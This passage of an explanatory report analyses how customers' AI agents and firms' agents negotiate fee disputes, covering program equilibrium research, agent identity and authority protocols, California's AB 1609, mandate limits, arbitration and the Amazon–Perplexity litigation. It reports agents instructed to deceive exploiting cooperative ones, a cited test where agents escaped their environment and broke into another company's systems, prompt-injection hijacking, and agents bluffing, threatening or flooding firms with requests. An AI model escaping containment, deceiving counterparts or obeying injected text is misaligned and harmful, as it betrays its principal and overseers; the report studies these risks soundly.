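Most failed negotiations were one vote short of a deal. An honest hard bargainer would reject an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one, the blocker would reject it too, and two rejections were enough to defeat it. In the main setting, this happened in about 90% of the failed negotiations between Gemini agents with trust scores. The hard bargainer usually knew who the blocker was, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the blocker's refusal made its own vote decisive.

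The mandates caused part of this problem by requiring hard bargainers to hold out for more than their minimum. The result also doesn't apply to every model. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in over 94% of negotiations without trust scores, which left little room for improvement.

In a dispute between two parties, trust has fewer uses because no third party can outvote an agent that is stalling. If the customer's agent learns that the firm's agent never goes above $30, its best option is to end the call and take the case to the bank, which is worth $40 to the customer. As in TASMAN, knowing this about the other side helps only if it changes what the agent does.

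### Agents that read each other's code

Players who act through software can cooperate even if they meet only once. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, describes Tennenholtz's example of a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects.

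If the service and the firm both submit this program, each scores 3. If the firm submits anything else, the service's program detects the difference and defects, so the firm scores at most 1. Neither side gains by changing its program, even if the two never meet again, so this is a program equilibrium. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) summarises the general result that a single meeting can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself.

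Two companies that write their own software can't be expected to produce identical programs, and a single extra space would make the programs different and lead both to defect. Oesterheld proposes a more tolerant program. It cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates without simulating. If the probability is 10%, this takes ten steps on average. The program resembles tit for tat, except that it copies a simulated move rather than a past one.

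*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could play this way. The researchers first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, so a customer's agent with the same skill would misjudge about one program in eight. Its accuracy was 84% when the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code. Models were less accurate on programs with random elements.

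Next, agents running on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each agent wrote ten in succession, and from the second onwards it could first read its opponent's previous program. Some agents were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The first programs often inspected their opponent's code as they played. Later ones mostly relied on the history of play, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and closer to tit for tat. Deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately.

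Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated what would happen if successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. Readable code therefore allowed cooperation but did not guarantee it. Because each program played ten rounds at a time, the experiment can't show whether language models would cooperate in a single meeting, the case that makes Tennenholtz's idea attractive.

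The equilibrium exists only if each side runs the code it shows the other, which is a serious problem in a fee dispute. The firm could show the customer's agent one program and run another, or replace the program just after the inspection.

Each side also wants to keep its prompt private, because the prompt contains its limit. If the sides published only their underlying models, they could check whether the models were identical, but they would learn almost nothing about what either agent will do, because two agents running on the same model can have opposite instructions.

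Even if a language model were fully disclosed, nobody could look through its billions of numbers to find out whether it would honour an agreement. The two sides could instead let their models negotiate and leave the final decision to a short program whose code shows what it will do in each case. But that program would depend on facts supplied by the models, such as the date on which the customer gave notice, and it would still cooperate if the date were false.

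## Verification, limits and handover to a person

The firm can look up when the customer gave notice, but it can't as easily check whether she sent the agent asking for her $120, because security questions only test what a caller knows. In the loan negotiation that Alfredo Rizzo described to 1to1 Media, the contact centre first suspected fraud. The agent then answered every question, including ones about personal history that a stolen wallet wouldn't reveal, but the call handler still didn't know whether to deal with it.

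### Who sent this agent, and to do what?

A firm has to know which agent is calling, whom it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. Current protocols identify agents well but do much less to establish their authority.

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is an open standard for messages between agents from different companies. Each agent can publish a card that lists its skills, and its maker can sign the card digitally. The signature shows that the card came from the internet domain it names, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) by AGNTCY, which develops identity software for agents. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that an attacker can copy a trusted agent's unsigned card and change only the address. AGNTCY also offers a signed badge that shows which organisation published an agent, so it could show that Meta made the agent but not that a particular customer sent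 it.

Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, lets an agent stop mid-task and ask for permission it lacks. The request can pass from agent to agent until it reaches a person. But the passages of the specification that AGNTCY quotes don't specify what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. Nor does one approval automatically cover later messages about the same task. Suppose the customer approves a $60 settlement, and the firm's agent then offers $55 and a free month. Whether her agent may accept depends on the software the companies use.

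AGNTCY's software can restrict an agent to certain tools and make it wait for approval before using others. It doesn't yet issue a permission that applies to one task and expires when the task ends. To show why this matters, AGNTCY cites an OpenAI security test in which agents with a legitimate goal escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems.

Proof of authority is more advanced for purchases. However, Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards, writes that today's systems still assume a person is at the checkout. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the customer signs a "mandate", a digital record of what the agent may buy and pay for. She can approve a finished purchase herself, or sign constraints in advance and let the agent complete a purchase within them. Ordinary software, not a language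 model, has to check the result, so persuasion and prompt injection can't change the outcome.

But AP2 covers purchases, and a refund of a broadband fee isn't one. AP2 also doesn't cover how one shopping agent passes its authority to another, or how to resolve a dispute, although its signed records could serve as evidence in one.

Proof of authority can also reveal a negotiating limit. If the customer's signed record allows her agent to settle for $40 or more, and the firm's agent reads it at the start of the call, she will probably get $40. AP2 reduces this problem because the agent presents only the constraints needed to check the purchase, and presents them together with the finished purchase. In a dispute, the customer could sign a permission to discuss the account, which the firm would see at the start, and approve the amount separately at the end.

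These schemes help much less over the phone, where a caller can't attach a signed file. The firm could instead message the customer's registered phone and ask her to confirm that the agent is hers. But her reply would also show the firm that the agent can reach her, which weakens any claim that the agent's limit is fixed.

Verification mainly prevents impersonation and slows the race to make more contacts. A firm that knows which customer a call concerns can treat ten calls about one fee as a single case, even if they come from ten numbers. Recognising the vendor might also improve behaviour on both sides, as lasting partnerships did in Tewolde and colleagues' games. But a verified agent can still lie about the notice period or refuse to compromise, and a failed check can prolong a call, as it did when the South Korean reporter's agent phoned a mobile operator.

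### Saying that the caller is an AI

AB 1609, a California customer service law signed by the governor in September 2026, forbids large businesses from presenting their chatbots as human. If a chatbot is likely to mislead a reasonable person, the business must disclose that it is a chatbot (text of the law in GovBuddy's *AB 1609*, 2026). The law places no such duty on a customer's AI agent.

An older California law applies to anyone who uses a bot. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), it bans misleading someone online about a bot's identity in order to deceive them and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. It defines a bot as an automated online account. An agent that phones to demand a refund probably falls outside this law.

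Firms can't count on their staff to recognize an AI voice. James Bednar told 1to1 Media that people who don't listen to AI voices all day find them hard to identify.

Disclosure could discourage stalling, because a firm that knows it is dealing with a machine cannot expect it to get tired. People in Ferraz and Houf's auctions bid less when they read that their opponent might be an AI trained to play optimally. But many businesses hang up on Muse, so an agent that says it is an AI may never get to present its case. Vendors have a reason to make their agents sound human as long as businesses hang up on those that disclose.

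### Limits in the mandate

A principal can limit an agent without the other side's cooperation. To compare the options, suppose each minute of the $120 call costs each side $1, and each agent makes one offer a minute. The firm's agent offers $30 and then $40. The customer's agent asks for $100 and then $90. Both repeat their last figures until minute 6, when the customer's agent threatens a complaint. In minute 7, the customer's agent raises its demand back to $100 and the firm's agent withdraws its offer.

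If the call fails, the customer can still go to her bank, an option worth $40 to her. The arbiter in the last row is as likely as the bank to award her the $120, but charges each side only $5 and requires no paperwork.

| Limit | Where it stops the call | What the customer can then expect |
|---|---|---|
| Her agent may make only five offers | After minute 5, before the threat | $35 |
| Her agent may spend only $10 on the dispute | After minute 10, with no second call | $30 |
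| Software blocks refunds below her limit or above the firm's | Nowhere, because there is no deal to block | $1 less every minute |
| Offers can contain only an amount and can't get worse | It blocks the threat, the higher demand and the withdrawal, but the deadlock continues | $1 less every minute |
| An arbiter decides after three minutes without movement | After minute 5 | $50 |

A cap on offers prevents a long deadlock, but a counterpart that knows about the cap can exploit it. If the firm's agent knows it will have the last word after the fifth offer, it can refuse everything until then and offer $41. The customer's agent should accept, because its alternative, the bank, is worth only $40. Keeping the cap secret or varying it from call to call would help prevent this.

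A spending cap has to cover the whole dispute, because an agent limited to $10 per call could still spend $100 over ten calls. The firm would refund at most $90, which is $50 more than going to the bank is worth to the customer. She therefore can't gain from a cap above $50, or above $25 if she expects to split that $50 evenly with the firm.

A cap on contacts works much better if both sides adopt it. In the Tullock contest at 60 cents a contact, a shared cap saves both sides money. But if only the customer stops at five contacts instead of 50, the firm does best by making about 27. She then has a 16% chance of winning and gains about $16 on average, roughly half the $30 she would gain without the cap.

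Automatic checks on profit and budget block loss-making contracts but not weak deals within both sides' limits. The checks can also reveal confidential limits. If a firm's agent will say whether its software would approve a given refund, a caller can find a whole-dollar cap between $0 and $120 in seven questions by halving the range each time, so the firm should limit the number of checks in each case.

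Restricting each offer to an amount leaves no room for threats or prompt injection. Structured replies also reduced echoing in Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiment, although the agents could still write freely in one field. The rule that offers can't get worse would prevent the rising demands that Zhou and colleagues found in every negotiation that broke down. But agents that can't take back a concession have a reason to start with extreme demands and concede slowly. An amount alone can't convey that the customer gave notice on time, so the firm would need separate fields for facts it can check.

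An arbiter reduces the amount the two sides have to fight over, because going to the bank costs them $50 together and this arbiter costs them $10. The customer would now accept no less than $55, and the firm would pay no more than $65. If the agents fought a war of attrition over that $10 instead of $50, the average call would last five minutes instead of 25. Games run by Tewolde and colleagues offer some support for using a third party, since models did far better with a mediator than in a single meeting without one. But their mediator could make moves for both players, which is more power than most firms would give an outsider.

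An arbiter who splits the difference would reward exaggeration, like the mediator in Myerson's example. One remedy is to make the arbiter choose one of the two final figures. An arbiter who thinks $65 is fair would then choose the firm's $50 over the customer's $90, so the customer's agent has a reason to ask for less. Cheap arbitration would also bring in new cases. An even chance of recovering $15 is worth paying $5 for, but not spending $20 worth of time on. The lower price would help customers with small, valid claims, but it could leave the firm with many more cases to answer.

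### California's right to a call handler

A person can end a deadlock by approving a refund above the agent's cap or by noticing that the two agents have misunderstood each other. An agent can also apply pressure by asking for a person. In a recorded call that Bednar heard, an AI caller asked for a supervisor after the call handler became suspicious and started to push back.

From January 2027, AB 1609 will give Californian customers a right to ask for a person. It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide, wherever they are based. During business hours, they must provide a simple way to request a "customer service agent", which the law defines as a natural person. They must then make a good-faith effort to either connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer a specific appointment within one business day of the request.

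Once the customer has reached a person, the firm must try to keep each further wait to 15 minutes and all waits together to an hour. The 15-minute rule doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Hospitals, credit-reporting agencies and lines used only between businesses are exempt, as are telecommunications services that comply with certain state rules, so whether the law covers the customer's broadband firm may depend on which of its services those rules govern.

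Only public prosecutors can directly enforce California's chatbot law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Customers may still be able to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*.

An AI agent has no rights of its own under AB 1609, because the law defines a customer as a natural person who lives in California. The text doesn't mention agents that act for customers. A customer could argue that her agent is only passing on her request, as a relative might. The firm could reply that it has to connect a customer, and that a machine isn't one. She would have the strongest case if her agent made the request and she joined the call when the person answered. No court has had reason to decide this, since the law is not yet in force.

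The text also contains no limit on how often a customer may ask, and no rule about bulk requests. Suppose a firm has 20 call handlers who each take six calls an hour, for a total of 1,200 calls in a ten-hour day, and it normally gets 800 requests a day. If agents made 600 extra requests every day, the queue would grow by 200 a day. After six working days, the next free appointment would be more than a business day away for both people and agents.

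The firm would not necessarily have broken the law. A firm meets the good-faith standard if it takes commercially reasonable measures designed to comply, and the law excuses failures caused by unforeseen circumstances beyond its reasonable control. A sudden flood of calls might qualify the first time, but the firm would find it harder to argue that the tenth was unforeseen. It could also combine duplicate requests from the same account, which would be much easier if it could verify whom each agent represents.

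Business groups objected to time limits even without considering AI callers. A coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that call handlers would rush, make mistakes and put customers' data at risk. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the response times too rigid, but it was criticising an earlier version that allowed only five minutes. The final law's appointment option answers part of this criticism. Neither group's argument is evidence of what will happen. The committee that reviewed the bill had some evidence that customers want to reach a person, from a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI immediately.

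The right to speak to a person also gives the customer bargaining power. Suppose a conversation with a call handler costs the firm $10, and the customer's agent will request one before going to the bank. This raises the firm's cost of failing to agree from $90 to $100, so it would pay up to $100 to settle. Lawmakers probably wanted to give firms a small extra incentive to settle valid complaints, but an agent can also threaten to request a conversation in support of a bad claim.

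A handover on one side can leave a tired person dealing with an AI agent that doesn't tire, as with the insurance worker in California. AB 1609 doesn't require the customer to come to the phone, so she should specify in her agent's mandate when it has to consult her, for example before it makes any threat. New York City has proposed a rule that would make businesses keep records of automated interactions for three years, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*. These records would also help when people take over a case, because a call handler with the full record wouldn't have to trust a summary by an agent that the other side had already persuaded.

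### Charges, loyalty and promises

Some causes of escalation are beyond any single principal's control. For example, both sides may keep making more contacts because neither wants to be the first to stop. A charge for each contact could slow this down, especially if each side paid it to the other.

In the Tullock contest, suppose a contact costs 60 cents to make and the caller also pays the other side $5.40. Each contact now costs the caller $6, so each side makes five instead of 50. Each side spends $30, but $27 of that goes to the other side, which pays the same amount back. Together, the two sides waste $6 instead of $60.

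The same charge could stop a customer from disputing a wrong $4 fee, and a firm that earned money from calls would have less reason to resolve problems the first time. Exempting the first few contacts would protect most ordinary customers. An exemption per account would work better than one per phone number, since an agent can easily change numbers.

A duty of loyalty would address the problem of agents that serve their vendor or counterpart instead of their principal. The vendor would have to put the customer's interests first, as a lawyer does for a client. A breach would be hard to prove, because customers, like the employees in Anthropic's office market, may not notice that they got a worse deal. Loyalty alone could also make escalation worse, because an agent that serves only its principal has a strong incentive to bluff and threaten. Agents would therefore also need duties of honesty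 to others, as lawyers have.

The firm's agent may also promise something it has no authority to give. If it offers $110 and the payment software then blocks any payment over $90, the customer will want the firm to honor the offer. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The outcome is less clear when the customer also has an AI agent. Rizzo asked whether agreements with such agents are legally binding but didn't answer.

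Holding firms to their agents' promises gives the firms a reason to deploy careful agents. Without exceptions, though, this rule would make prompt injection very profitable, since a hijacked agent could promise $10,000. Courts could make exceptions for promises that no reasonable customer would believe or that the customer's agent obtained by manipulation. The two sides could also agree that no settlement is binding until both sign a record of it, which would resolve most disputes about what the agents said.

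### Must a firm let the agent in?

A customer's agent can't use any of these rules if the firm refuses to deal with it. The main court case on this question is Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, over an agent in Perplexity's Comet browser that logs in to customers' Amazon accounts and places orders. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop, finding that it had probably broken laws against computer hacking. Temporary stays kept the order from taking effect while Perplexity appealed, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

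The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned the order on 4 August. It reasoned that the hacking law concerns access by a person and that the agent is a tool, so Perplexity's users, rather than Perplexity itself, had accessed Amazon. McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the decision is narrow. The court didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and it noted in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

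Amazon has since relied more on its contracts with customers. On the evening of 20 September, it began blocking Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. The next day, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). By 1 December, a judge had dismissed some of the claims against Perplexity but allowed those about its iPhone and iPad assistant to continue (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The appeals court's reasoning relied partly on information passing through the user's own device, so a court might rule differently on an agent that works through its maker's servers.

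Perplexity argues that people should be free to choose whatever AI they want. It accuses Amazon of blocking agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The appeals court gave this argument some support, finding that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The argument is stronger in customer service, where a firm could outlast its customers by answering with an AI agent that never tires while insisting that they call in person.

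Amazon replies that services which buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as it says food delivery apps must do with restaurants. It also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Firms need some power to refuse agents, because otherwise they would have to admit those that flood them with requests or try to hijack their systems.

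Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the case alongside McCarthy, accepts that websites need this power but expects them to claim too much of it. He also warns that if users are the ones who access Amazon, Amazon could sue them. A customer might then break a contract simply by using an agent that the firm's terms forbid.

Refusing all agents would also encourage them to imitate human shoppers or call from new numbers, and firms would then have to invest in detecting them. If firms instead admitted any agent that can prove whom it represents, and limited each dispute to one open case, vendors would have a reason to identify their agents and firms could still turn away floods of calls.

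The case for requiring firms to deal with verified agents is stronger for disputes than for shopping. If Amazon blocks a shopper's agent, the shopper can buy elsewhere, but the customer with the $120 fee can get a refund only from the firm that charged it or through her bank. A law could therefore let firms refuse shopping agents but require them to deal with a verified agent about money they have already taken.
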